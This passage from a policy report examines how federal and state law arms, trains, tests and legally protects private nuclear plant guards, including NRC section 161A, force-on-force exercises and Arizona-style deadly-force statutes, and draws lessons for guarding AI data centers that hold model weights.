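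It is unclear why Congress dropped the arrest powers. The 2002 report contains no argument against them. In a separate statement, Smith, Inhofe and two other Republicans welcomed the inclusion of S. 1586. They also said that after the committee's vote, the Commission had sent detailed comments asking for changes to the larger bill, but they did not list the changes.

Congress may have granted weapons permission without arrest powers for at least two reasons. First, guards needed Congress to override state gun laws, because neither the Commission nor a plant's owner could, but local police could already make arrests. Second, arrest powers would have turned thousands of private employees into something close to federal police officers, with no federal agency as their employer. The Energy Department can at least end its contracts with the companies that supply its guards, while the Commission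 only regulates the plants.

### The laws that section 161A overrides

Section 161A, in the U.S. Code, lets the Commission authorize guards to have and use weapons despite seven provisions of federal law. They fall into four groups:

- Machine guns: the 1986 ban on private possession.
- Movement between states: limits on taking machine guns and short-barreled weapons across state lines, and on transferring guns to residents of other states.
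- Sales: rules that stop a licensed dealer from selling a gun to someone who can't lawfully have it under state or local law, or from selling machine guns and short-barreled weapons without federal authorization.
- Imports: two provisions that keep out most machine guns, short-barreled weapons and guns without a sporting purpose.

If Congress had overridden only the bans on possession, and not those on sales, a plant could have been allowed to own a rifle that no dealer could lawfully sell to it.

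Section 161A also overrides any state or local law that "prohibits" the transfer, receipt, possession, transport, import or use of the listed weapons. The list includes handguns, rifles, shotguns, machine guns, ammunition, "semiautomatic assault weapons" and large-capacity magazines. The section takes its definitions of most of these terms from federal gun law, but it doesn't define assault weapons or large-capacity magazines. The federal ban that defined them expired in 2004, a year before Congress passed the section. This hardly matters for assault weapons, because the list also covers rifles in general. It's less clear which magazines are covered, because states that limit them don't all set the same limit. An AI statute could avoid the question by covering any magazine that state law forbids.

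The Commission can't authorize a guard who belongs to a category of people, such as those with felony convictions, whom federal or state law bars from having firearms. If a state bars more categories of people than federal law does, the state's longer list applies. In effect, the federal government decides which weapons the guards at a plant may carry, but the state can still disqualify particular guards.

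### What the Commission must find

Before it authorizes a plant's guards, the Commission must determine that they need the weapons to do their jobs. The guards must have completed any required training in firearms and tactics. The permission covers guards employed by the licensee or its contractors, but only for their official duties.

The guards must also be protecting either a facility that the Commission has designated or radioactive material "or other property" that a licensee owns or possesses. The Commission must find that the material or property is significant to the common defense and security or to public health and safety. The same rule covers shipments to and from a licensee's facility.

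"Other property" is broad enough in theory to include a server holding model weights, but only if the server belongs to a nuclear licensee or is in its possession. An AI developer doesn't become a licensee by building a data center beside a reactor and buying its electricity. The Commission therefore can't use section 161A for the guards at an ordinary facility that holds model weights.

Section 161A requires the Justice Department to check each guard's background, using fingerprints and the same federal database that gun dealers use. The Attorney General also had to approve the Commission's guidelines, and the section could not take effect until the Commission issued them.

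### What guards still cannot do

A guard at a nuclear plant in California could have federal permission to carry a machine gun but only a private citizen's power of arrest, with the same risk of being sued for false arrest. Any greater arrest power has to come from the state.

Section 161A doesn't clearly protect guards after a shooting either. It overrides state laws that prohibit the "use" of the listed weapons, which most naturally means that a state can't punish a guard for firing a banned type of gun. It's much harder to read "use" as overriding homicide law, which applies whatever the weapon. A guard who shot an intruder would probably have to justify the shooting under state law, and a few states, including Arizona, have special rules for nuclear plants.

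The Commission's regulations don't solve the problem. For example, a spent-fuel storage site whose guards have weapons under section 161A must train them to use sufficient force, including deadly force. But this training requirement doesn't give guards a legal right to shoot, and the Commission can't use it to create a defense to a state homicide charge.

Giving guards weapons but no arrest powers suits a reactor better than a data center. The people most likely to overwhelm a plant's guards are armed attackers, whom the guards can shoot in self-defense because their own lives are at risk. The police can make the arrests afterward. Someone stealing model weights may be an unarmed employee with a drive. A guard would need to detain that person and search a bag. A machine gun doesn't help with that, and section 161A authorizes only weapons.

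### Four years to write the guidelines

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on regulations before the Attorney General had approved the guidelines. In October 2006 it proposed a broad set of security rules for power reactors that included the new weapons authority. When it finished the broad rules in March 2009, it had to leave out the weapons provisions because the guidelines were still unfinished and section 161A had therefore not taken effect (*Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications*, 2023).

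The Commission published the guidelines on September 11, 2009, four years after Congress passed the law and less than six months after the broad rules came out. It then had to restart the weapons regulations with a new proposal in February 2011. The Attorney General must also approve changes to the guidelines, so the Commission needed approval for revisions in 2014 and 2019.

The 2014 revision required firearms background checks only for guards at facilities that applied for special weapons authority. The original guidelines would have required checks for guards at every facility in a designated class, even if the owner did not want special weapons. The Commission's staff concluded that this would cost those owners money without making anyone safer.

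The Commission also had to decide how much of a site to cover. In its early discussions with the Justice Department, it wanted to begin with power reactors and facilities holding Category I nuclear material. In 2013 it proposed adding storage sites for spent fuel at reactors, because the same guards often protect both. Otherwise, a guard might have been allowed to carry a rifle at the reactor but not at the fuel store next to it. An AI statute would need to address the same problem in a building where one guard force protects a hall that contains weights and several halls that don't.

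After the 2011 proposal, ten licensees at eight sites asked for permission to use weapons that other laws prohibited, rather than wait for the final regulations. In June 2013 the Commission issued an order making them eligible to apply. Two licensees at the same site withdrew, and the Commission approved the other eight, at seven sites. The first approvals came in September 2015, ten years after Congress had made them possible, and the rest came in January 2016.

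The final regulations took effect in April 2023, more than 17 years after the statute. Part of the delay came from the Commission's choices, such as adding facilities and reissuing its proposal twice. But Congress had also given the Commission and the Attorney General no deadline for the guidelines. For AI facilities, Congress could set a deadline, or put temporary rules in the statute that would apply until the agencies agreed on permanent ones.

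### Preemption with and without enhanced weapons

The two main sections of the 2023 regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations are section 73.15, which covers the weapons, and section 73.17, which covers the background checks. The Commission first makes a class of facilities eligible, and a licensee in that class can then choose to apply for the authority.

A licensee can apply for either of two kinds of authority. The simpler one is "stand-alone preemption authority," which lets guards have weapons that state, local or certain federal laws prohibit, but not enhanced weapons. A plant might use it for semiautomatic rifles or large magazines that its state has banned. All eight licensees the Commission approved in 2015 and 2016 received this kind of authority.

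"Combined preemption authority and enhanced weapons authority" also covers machine guns, short-barreled rifles and short-barreled shotguns, which owners must register under the National Firearms Act of 1934. The application is more demanding because the licensee must justify its request, name the particular weapons it wants, and describe how it will train the guards who use them. The guards must complete that training and qualify on the weapons before carrying them, and must requalify periodically.

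Plants with the Commission's permission must still follow the normal federal controls on machine guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) must approve in advance every transfer of an enhanced weapon to a plant, and the plant must show the seller a copy of the Commission's approval letter. Handing a weapon to a guard at the start of a shift doesn't count as a transfer, as long as the guard returns it at the end. A plant also needs ATF's approval to take the weapons to another state, even though section 161A would have let the Commission override the restriction on moving them between states.

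Licensees must count their enhanced weapons every month and check each serial number once a year. If the numbers don't match, the plant has 24 hours to find the reason. If it can't, it must treat the weapon as lost or stolen and notify the Commission, ATF and the local police. A plant that gives up its authority must transfer the weapons to someone who can lawfully have them or surrender them to ATF for destruction.

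These controls address a danger that guard laws can create. A site with machine guns is a target for theft, possibly by its own employees. To keep them, an AI company that has none today would have to build armories and maintain the same kind of records. Semiautomatic rifles would probably be enough for many companies, and stand-alone preemption would avoid most of this work.

Alongside the regulations, the Commission issued Regulatory Guide 5.86, which advises licensees on both kinds of authority and on the background checks. Such guides describe acceptable ways to comply but, unlike regulations, are not binding.

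### The firearms background check

Every guard whose duties require access to weapons covered by the authority must pass a background check. The FBI compares the guard's fingerprints with its records and runs the guard's details through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which gun dealers use to screen customers. The licensee sends the information to the Commission on Form 754.

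If the system returns "denied" or "delayed," the guard can't have access to the weapons. The plant must wait for a satisfactory result, whereas federal law generally lets a gun shop complete a sale to most customers if the FBI hasn't reached a decision within three business days. A guard who appeals can't use the weapons during the appeal.

The licensee must repeat the check at least every five years, and after any break in a guard's service. A change of guard contractor doesn't count as a break, which is sensible because the same guards may keep working at a site when a new company takes over the contract.

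Up to five years can pass between background checks, so guards must also report any event that disqualifies them from having firearms under federal law, such as a felony conviction. They have 72 hours to tell the licensee, which must take the guard off armed duty and notify the Commission. Guards receive training every year on what disqualifies them.

The firearms check shows only whether the law bars a person from having a gun, not whether the person is trustworthy. The regulations therefore prohibit licensees from using it in place of the investigations that the Commission requires before someone can have access to a plant or to secret information. A foreign agent with no criminal record could pass the check. A guard statute for AI companies, which have to worry about spies as well as thieves, would need a separate investigation of trustworthiness.

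### How many plants applied, and what commenters changed

Few plants have shown interest in the federal weapons permission. The Congressional Budget Office counted 84 commercial nuclear sites in 2002, and only eight sites had asked for stand-alone preemption by 2013. A Federal Register notice from March 2026 estimates that six licensees a year will submit background check forms for 360 guards in total. Its estimate of the work involved works out to a little over two hours per form.

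Few plants applied for the authority, most likely because guards in most states could already carry suitable rifles. Preemption helps a plant only if some law would otherwise forbid the weapons it wants, so a similar AI statute might matter a great deal in states with strict gun laws and very little elsewhere. The authority may still have been useful to the plants that did apply, and it did not cost much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the total cost of the 2023 rule at about $3 million for itself and the industry, including new reporting requirements that apply to many more sites than the weapons authority does.

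The public also showed little interest. The Commission received 18 comment submissions on the 2011 proposal and its two supplements. Eight came from private citizens, five from licensees, three from two industry organizations, and one each from a federal agency and a member of Congress. Most generally supported the rule.

The Commission answered the individual objections in two separate documents, but it described some of the results when it published the final rule. It had extended the comment period on the 2011 proposal from 90 to 180 days because people asked for more time. It clarified how it would judge applications for stand-alone preemption, partly because of comments and partly because of what its staff had learned from the early applicants. The staff also used feedback from public meetings in 2011 and 2015 to help set the timetable. Plants that already had permission under the earlier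 orders had until January 2024 to switch to the new rules and did not have to apply again.

No comment could have gotten the guards arrest powers, because Congress left those powers out of section 161A and the Commission can't add them. The Commission can decide which facilities are eligible under that section and what an application must contain.

### The duty to report suspicious activity

The 2023 rule also requires nuclear sites to report more to the government, whether or not they have special weapons. They must notify the Commission of security events within 15 minutes to eight hours, depending on how serious the event is. Previously, the deadline was one hour for all events.

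Many sites must now also report suspicious activity to the local police, the FBI and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and to the Federal Aviation Administration if an aircraft is involved. Suspicious activity might include photographing the gates or asking employees how the guards work. Companies had been reporting it voluntarily since 2001, but the Commission found that the reports were inconsistent in content and timing. Its inspectors will check that a company has a reporting procedure and follows it, but they don't intend to dispute the company's judgment about whether an event was suspicious.

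AI data centers have no general duty of this kind. Congress could impose one without arming anybody, and it would probably be more useful at first than a weapons law. If companies had to report attempted intrusions, the government would know much better whether their guards needed federal powers.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. The weapons authority remains in place, but in February 2026 the Commission ended work on a rule, under way since 2015, that would have extended it to enhanced weapons for protecting spent fuel in storage and in transit. The Commission cited a lack of interest from additional classes of licensees and a change in its priorities. It can still grant the authority through an order or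 a license condition if a facility outside the eligible classes applies, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Being Discontinued by the NRC* (2026).

That fallback would be useful in an AI statute because an agency could write general rules for the facilities it expected to cover and deal with an unusual one through an individual order. The Commission used orders this way for the first eight licensees, although it later described the process as inefficient and less transparent than regulations.

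In June 2026 the Commission proposed a much larger overhaul of its security rules, which would replace many detailed requirements with performance standards and let companies choose any methods that worked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) estimates that the changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. Its summary of the main changes covers training, access to plants, cybersecurity and event reports, but doesn't mention enhanced weapons or firearms preemption.

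The comment period ended on July 27. The proposal was evidently still pending on October 22, when the Commission finalized a rule on reactor test data. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, strongly criticized the proposal. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, he argues that local police are a poor substitute for highly trained private guards because other emergencies may delay them and they lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. The group did welcome a part of the proposal that would strengthen protection against theft of some nuclear fuels that terrorists could use to make weapons.

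Lyman's argument about who can stop an attack is persuasive when the attacker is a trained team assaulting a reactor. It applies less well to arrests, which plant guards already leave mostly to the police.

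## How nuclear guards are trained, tested and inspected

Lyman's preference for private guards over the police depends on the guards being good at their jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells plant owners what kind of attack their guards must be able to defeat, sets minimum standards for hiring and training, and stages mock attacks to test the guards. Since 2025 it has been relaxing many of these rules, and it plans to let the owners run the mock attacks themselves.

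### The attackers that guards must be able to defeat

A design basis threat is the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It covers their characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which gives results for 2025. Power plants must defend against sabotage that could release radiation. Two privately owned fuel factories, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, handle highly enriched uranium and must also defend against theft. These factories are more like a facility that holds model weights than reactors are, because their guards fail if a thief gets away with the material.

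The public version of the threat describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die. They have automatic weapons and explosives, can split into several teams, and may have help from an insider. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. After September 11, 2001, the Commission ordered plants to add guards, patrols, posts and barriers. The Federal Register (2009) notice describing those orders omits the specifics, which are confidential.

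The Commission tries to describe the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably defeat, so the description depends on what guards can manage as well as what attackers might do. In 2007 the Commission decided to leave the deliberate crash of a large aircraft out of the description, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2009.

### Where the company's duty ends and the government's begins

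Section 50.13 of the Commission's regulations, which dates from 1967, says that a company applying for a reactor license doesn't have to protect the plant against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (CustomsMobile, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The Atomic Energy Commission wrote the rule after an opponent of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida argued that they needed protection against an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

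The exemption also appears in Part 53, the rules for new reactors that the Commission published in March 2026. The new wording, in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, covers license holders as well as applicants.

The phrase "other person" could include a terrorist group, yet plants have to defend against attackers who closely resemble terrorists. In practice, the limit on this duty seems to depend more on the scale of the attack than on who sent the attackers. Guards must be ready for a team with rifles and explosives, while the government is responsible for defending against missiles and military aircraft.

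This wording would cause trouble in a law for AI companies, because a company could argue that it had no duty to stop a break-in by a foreign government's agents. Foreign governments are among the most likely thieves of model weights. Congress could instead excuse companies from defending against military force, such as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers, but still require them to protect against espionage, theft and sabotage by foreign agents.

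### Hiring and fitness standards

Appendix B to Part 73 of the Commission's regulations (reproduced by FindLaw) sets the standards for plant guards. An armed guard must be at least 21, have a high school diploma or pass an equivalent exam, and have no felony conviction that reflects on their reliability. Their vision, with glasses if needed, must be at least 20/30 in the better eye and 20/40 in the other. Hearing loss in the better ear can't average more than 30 decibels across three test frequencies. A psychologist, psychiatrist or suitably trained physician must find that the guard has no emotional instability that would interfere with the job.

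Each company designs its own fitness test, which must imitate conditions at its site and needs the Commission's approval. Guards with a role in responding to an attack must complete at least 40 hours of on-the-job training in subjects such as tactical movement, communications and the use of force. Every guard must show once a year that they still meet the physical standards.

The Energy Department sets its standards in Part 1046, the eCFR's *Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards for Protective Force Personnel*. Its unarmed guards have no arrest authority. Armed guards must meet one of three physical standards, depending on their post:

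- Fixed post: guards at gates and similar positions must be able to shoot from cover, use nonlethal weapons, and arrest and handcuff a suspect.
- Basic readiness: guards who move around the site to defend it must also run half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds and, starting from the ground, sprint 40 yards in 8.5 seconds.
- Advanced readiness: guards who cover a lot of ground on foot, and members of special response teams, must run a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds and sprint the 40 yards in 8 seconds.

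The eCFR's *SPO physical readiness qualification standards and procedures* requires new guards to pass the test for their post before they start active duty. The department's vision standard, 20/25 in the better eye, is slightly stricter than the Commission's, and its guards must be able to smell smoke. A doctor evaluates them every year, and a guard who fails can ask for a review by an independent physician and then appeal to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals.

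The three levels would suit a data center, where most guards would work at doors and checkpoints. A company would need fast runners only if it kept a response team. If Congress set one demanding standard for all guards, companies would have to turn away people who could guard a door well.

### Training in shooting and in the law

Guards at fuel factories and other nuclear sites that aren't power reactors must score at least 70 percent of the possible points with a handgun and 80 percent with a semiautomatic rifle. With a shotgun, they must put half the pellets inside the target's silhouette. They retake the tests at least every 12 months. Reactor guards need the same percentages with handguns and rifles.

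For sites other than reactors, Appendix B also lists 100 subjects that training plans must consider. They include the authority of private guards, powers of arrest, searches, deadly force, and how to respond to strikes and demonstrations. Weapons training covers when to draw and point a gun. Lessons on demonstrators and on drawing a weapon would have helped the guards at Y-12. Training in arrest law is useful because guards need to know how little state law may allow them to do.

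The same part of the appendix says it doesn't authorize companies to investigate anyone's reading habits or political or religious beliefs. After the attacks of 2026, AI companies may be tempted to screen guards for hostility to AI, so Congress might want a similar clause. The clause could still let companies act on threats and other conduct.

### How a force-on-force exercise works

Congress required mock attacks in 2005, in section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2210d). At least once every three years, the Commission must evaluate how well the guards at each site it selects can defend against the design basis threat. The evaluation must include a force-on-force exercise, in which a trained team carries out a mock attack on the site. The Commission must also limit conflicts of interest, make companies correct serious defects, and report the results to Congress every year. Before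 September 11, 2001, the Commission tested each plant only once every eight years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The process takes about a month. It begins with a planning week, when the Commission's inspectors tour the site, study its defenses and use a model of the plant to work through possible attacks. With help from active-duty members of the U.S. Special Operations Command, they devise scenarios aimed at weak points. The mock attackers turn these into a detailed plan, which the inspectors approve and give to the company so that it can prepare the exercise.

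The attack takes place two weeks later. In the meantime, the attackers rehearse, and the company can object to parts of the plan it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The Commission will lengthen this gap to three weeks in 2027 because companies asked for more time.

During the exercise week, one guard force protects the plant while a second fights the mock battle, using blank ammunition and laser equipment that registers hits. At a reactor, the attackers try to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or its spent fuel. They pretend to destroy what they reach. At the fuel factories, they may try to steal nuclear material instead. Afterward, the guards and managers critique their own performance, and the inspectors check that the company has recorded every problem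 and plans to fix it.

The attackers are not fully independent of the nuclear industry. One team works under the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, and the other under two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*. Inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams. The Commission writes the scenarios itself and borrows the laser equipment from the Energy Department.

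### The results for 2025

In 2025 the Commission completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections, including one at a fuel factory. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. A marginal rating meant that the guards protected the target set as a whole but the attackers reached part of it. The Commission canceled three more exercises because of bad weather and a government shutdown. From 2018 through 2025, it recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

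These results are encouraging, but outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were, because the details of the threat and the scenarios are secret. The Commission also rated all eight failures as having very low security significance. Some of these ratings may be low because a company can correct a weakness before a real attack, but it's surprising that none was higher.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in a plant's security plans, even at plants it has tested many times. In some exercises, observers noticed that guards were at risk of shooting each other, and plants improved how the guards moved and identified targets.

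Inspectors also make routine visits to check equipment, access controls, training and cybersecurity. In 2025 these visits and the exercises produced 61 findings at power plants, 41 of them about cybersecurity. An AI company is at least as exposed to network attacks as a power plant, so a regulator that inspected only the company's guards would probably miss most of the security problems.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

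Guards in an exercise know that an attack is coming. On an ordinary night they may not be alert at all, as the Commission learned in 2007 at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner, Exelon, had hired the guard company Wackenhut.

In March 2007, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the Commission that guards were sleeping on duty. The Commission asked Exelon to investigate, Exelon found no evidence, and the Commission closed the case that August. Meanwhile, a guard named Kerry Beal had been filming his colleagues asleep in the "ready room," where armed guards waited between patrols. WCBS, a New York television station, obtained the video, told the Commission about it in September and then broadcast it.

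The Commission sent a special inspection team, which confirmed that guards had been sleeping. Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract and began employing the guards itself. In December the Commission asked every nuclear plant how it kept its guards attentive, and it later changed how it passed complaints on to companies. In January 2009 it proposed a $65,000 fine against Exelon.

The Commission's inspectors worked at the plant every day but missed the problem. The Commission's larger failure was relying on the company to investigate itself after someone reported the problem. For AI facilities, Congress could require the regulator to interview guards and visit unannounced when it receives a complaint about them. Congress would also need to protect guards who complain, as federal law already does for nuclear workers.

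In 2009 the Commission began limiting the working hours of guards and other plant staff to reduce fatigue. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring yearly fatigue reports because plants have seldom needed exceptions to the limits. Plants would still have to keep the records for inspectors.

### Fewer inspections and company-run exercises

In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to cut the effort spent on security inspections by about half. According to Nuclear News, the plan replaces eight of the 11 inspection procedures with two new ones and reduces routine inspection from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

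The Commission will also stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. Jeremy Groom, a senior Commission official, told Nuclear News that the labels had encouraged both sides to focus on winning instead of learning. That may be true, but the public and most of Congress will find it harder to see whether guards are getting worse.

Until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the Commission will keep running the exercises but give companies a larger role in planning them. After that, it will only observe one exercise that the company conducts. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the decision memo, requires a transition plan by June 2028 and a prompt adjustment of oversight if performance declines significantly. Groom said the Commission would still choose the target. He also argued that companies would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their own plants best.

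The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the Commission in July 2025 to stop running the exercises. The industry had already proposed much the same arrangement after agency staff leaked their objections to an earlier attempt to end the tests, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*.

The new arrangement may conflict with section 170D, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to conduct the evaluations and limit conflicts of interest. The Commission lists three safeguards against such conflicts: independent attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the agency writes. It doesn't use any of them when it observes a company's own exercise. Unless the transition plan includes new safeguards, a company will be able to give its guards an easy test. Congress could prevent this at AI facilities by requiring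 the regulator to choose the attackers and write the scenario.

### The proposed rules for guards and small reactors

The security overhaul that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 would also drop the requirements for written exams and 40 hours of on-the-job training, and let companies decide how to make sure that guards have the necessary skills. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year, down from four. Each guard would have to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold one annually.

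Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They could rely on the police for some or all of their armed response, but a plant relying only on outside responders would need the Commission's approval in advance. Existing plants could keep their current arrangements. In September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed January 12, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule. A separate licensing rule for microreactors was expected two weeks later.

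Security rules would be most lenient for reactors where a company's analysis showed that attackers within the design basis threat couldn't cause a release of radiation above set dose limits, even with no guards or operators to stop them. These reactors would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule, including its requirements for armed guards, but rules on cybersecurity and protecting sensitive information would still apply. If a plant's safety depended on guards or operators, the company would have to show that they would perform their roles. Small and advanced reactors are most likely to qualify for the exemption because their designers can build in protection from the start.

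Congress could apply the same idea to AI by exempting a company from needing an armed force if it could show that thieves who seized its servers would get only encrypted data they couldn't read. The exemption would reward companies for making theft useless. But an expert reviewer would have to be able to test the claim, and a mistake in the encryption or the handling of keys could leave a valuable model with very little protection.

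### What an AI regulator would have to do

Congress could adopt some of the nuclear rules without creating a new agency. Age limits, eyesight standards, shooting scores and minimum training hours could go into the statute or a government contract, and an accredited trainer could certify that guards met them. Such rules are easy to check, but a guard force that meets them might still fail to stop a real attack.

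Other parts need permanent staff with access to secret intelligence. They would have to decide what attackers AI companies must be ready for, revise that description as the threat changes, approve security plans, judge requests for exemptions, design mock attacks and investigate complaints. No federal agency does this for private AI facilities. NIST has drafted guidance on data center security, but it has no inspectors who could order a company to replace a broken alarm.

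An AI regulator could borrow some of this expertise at first. The Energy Department already lends laser equipment to the Commission. A working group that included both agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency reviewed their exercise scenarios and found that their approaches were largely the same. The department also keeps a catalog of approved attack scenarios for each of its sites. Its testers could run the first exercises at AI facilities, although they would have to learn what a thief would target in a server hall.

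The regulator would also need reliable funding. During the six-week government shutdown of October and November 2025, the guards stayed on duty but the Commission paused its routine security inspections. It completed 162 security inspections that year, down from 180 in 2024.

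## Arizona's nuclear guard law and the limits on deadly force to stop a theft

Guards at private nuclear plants train to fight off armed attackers, but federal law doesn't settle when they may shoot. According to TerraPower's *Supplemental Background Information* (2025), which the reactor developer gave to Wyoming lawmakers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to teach armed guards about deadly force "as authorized by applicable state law." In most states, that is the same self-defense law that applies to everyone else. Arizona has a special law that lets nuclear guards use deadly force to prevent certain crimes, mostly violent ones, but not theft.

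### An old complaint from the nuclear industry

The gap in federal law is older than section 161A. In *Domestic Safeguards in the Nuclear Industry*, Uhrig (1979), who worked for the utility Florida Power & Light, argued that the Commission's legal basis for requiring plants to defend themselves with deadly force was too weak. Uhrig also complained that the rules on catching, holding and pursuing intruders were vague.

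The Commission had answered similar complaints in 1978, when it proposed rules for guarding nuclear material that a thief could use in a bomb. Companies had to instruct their guards to prevent or impede theft, but a guard was to use only as much force as the intruder used. If the intruder used none, the rules did not require the guard to use any. They mentioned deadly force only for self-defense and the defense of others. The Commission did not intend to override state law, and a company that thought the instructions were illegal in its state could request an exemption. In a letter enclosing this explanation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) told an industry group that the need for more legal protection for guards had "not been clearly established."

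Private guards therefore had less freedom to shoot a thief than the Energy Department later gave its contractors' guards, even when both were protecting material for a bomb.

### Which guards and sites Arizona covers

Arizona's rules are in sections 13-4901 to 13-4904 of its Revised Statutes. The section on force, Arizona Revised Statutes' *§13-4903 Use of force; armed nuclear security guards* (2005), was already in the code in 2005, so the state was probably not reacting to section 161A, which Congress passed that year.

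Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-4901. Definitions*, an armed nuclear security guard must work at a commercial nuclear power station, be part of a security plan approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and meet the Commission's requirements for carrying a gun. The station must be owned by a utility, a city or a group of them. The law covers the whole property, but some provisions also refer to a "structure or fenced yard," which must have signs warning that trespassing is a felony.

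Arizona relies on the Commission to decide who is fit to guard a nuclear station. The Arizona Legislature's *32-2606. Exceptions* exempts people doing security work at these stations from the state's ordinary guard licensing law. A state could not easily do the same for AI companies, because no federal agency approves their security plans or sets requirements for their guards.

### When an Arizona guard may use force

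The Arizona Legislature's *13-4903. Use of force; armed nuclear security guards* allows physical force short of deadly force if a guard reasonably believes it is necessary to stop trespassing, some kinds of property damage, or certain weapons offenses. A guard may use deadly force if the guard reasonably believes it is necessary for either of two purposes:

- To prevent murder, manslaughter, certain aggravated assaults, kidnapping, first- or second-degree burglary, arson, armed robbery or terrorism.
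- To defend the guard or someone else against deadly force that an attacker is using or is about to use.

The guard may also threaten deadly force to protect people against the potential use of force, even if shooting would not yet be lawful. This helps with a problem at Y-12, where the federal rules gave little guidance on when to draw or point a gun.

The law expands a guard's rights less than the list suggests. Section 13-411 of Arizona law already lets anyone use deadly force when immediately necessary to prevent many of the same crimes, including murder, kidnapping, armed robbery and arson of an occupied building. The nuclear law adds terrorism and the arson of unoccupied buildings and other property. It also omits the word "immediately," which appears in the state's ordinary self-defense rule (Arizona Revised Statutes, *13-405. Justification; use of deadly physical force*), so a guard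 may be able to act somewhat earlier than an ordinary citizen.

In Arizona, breaking into a commercial building to steal something is generally third-degree burglary, which the law's burglary provision does not cover. If the thief has a gun or explosives, the crime becomes first-degree burglary, which the provision does cover. If Arizona extended this law to AI facilities, guards could shoot an armed burglar when necessary, but could not shoot an unarmed one merely to save the weights.

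### Detention and lawsuits

The Arizona Legislature's *13-4904. Detention authority; armed nuclear security guards* also allows guards to hold a person for the police "in a reasonable manner and for a reasonable time" if they suspect that person of an offense that would justify either level of force. A guard who reasonably but wrongly detains someone has a defense to a lawsuit or a criminal charge. California's citizen's arrest law gives guards much less protection.

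But the list of crimes for which guards may detain someone doesn't include theft either. An employee with a valid badge who copies a file has not necessarily trespassed, committed burglary or damaged anything. If Congress copied Arizona's list into a law for AI companies, the law would omit the crime for which their guards most need the power to detain people.

Guards can't be sued successfully for force that the law justifies. Arizona's section doesn't expressly extend this immunity to their employer, though an injured person would usually rather sue a power company than a guard.

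### Similar laws in Kansas, Georgia and Michigan

In May 2025, TerraPower's security manager, Melissa Darlington, told Wyoming lawmakers that nine of the 28 states with commercial nuclear plants had passed laws to protect guards, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers revisit nuclear and pick up two bill drafts* (2025).

Kansas's 2006 law is similar to Arizona's. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Nuclear security guard; use of force; use of deadly force, when* also does not list theft among the grounds for using deadly force, but it extends civil immunity to the guard's employer and the plant's owner.

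In the same year, Georgia passed a law that protects guards, employers and owners from lawsuits over a guard's good-faith work under a federally approved security plan. The Georgia Code's *Immunity From Liability for Officers Providing Security at Nuclear Facilities* (2020) also covers guards on neighboring property if they work under a written agreement with the local police. Such an agreement would be useful at a data center, where a thief might reach the parking lot next door.

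Michigan goes further than Arizona and Kansas. The Michigan Legislature's *Security Act for Nuclear Energy* (2014) lets guards use deadly force if they honestly and reasonably believe it is necessary to deter someone who threatens to steal or divert special nuclear material, or to cause a release of radiation by sabotage. The intruder doesn't have to be armed. The wording is loose, because shooting to "deter a threat" of theft could mean shooting before the thief has taken anything. The plant must post warnings about deadly force at its entrances and along its perimeter.

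According to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Security Act for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), lawmakers wanted the bill because they did not know how much force a guard could lawfully use against an unarmed person who cut through a fence and ignored warnings. Prosecutors had recently charged a Michigan man with felonious assault for holding an unarmed trespasser on his rural property while carrying an unloaded shotgun. Supporters also argued that nuclear guards had to perform like soldiers or a SWAT team but lacked the immunity of government employees.

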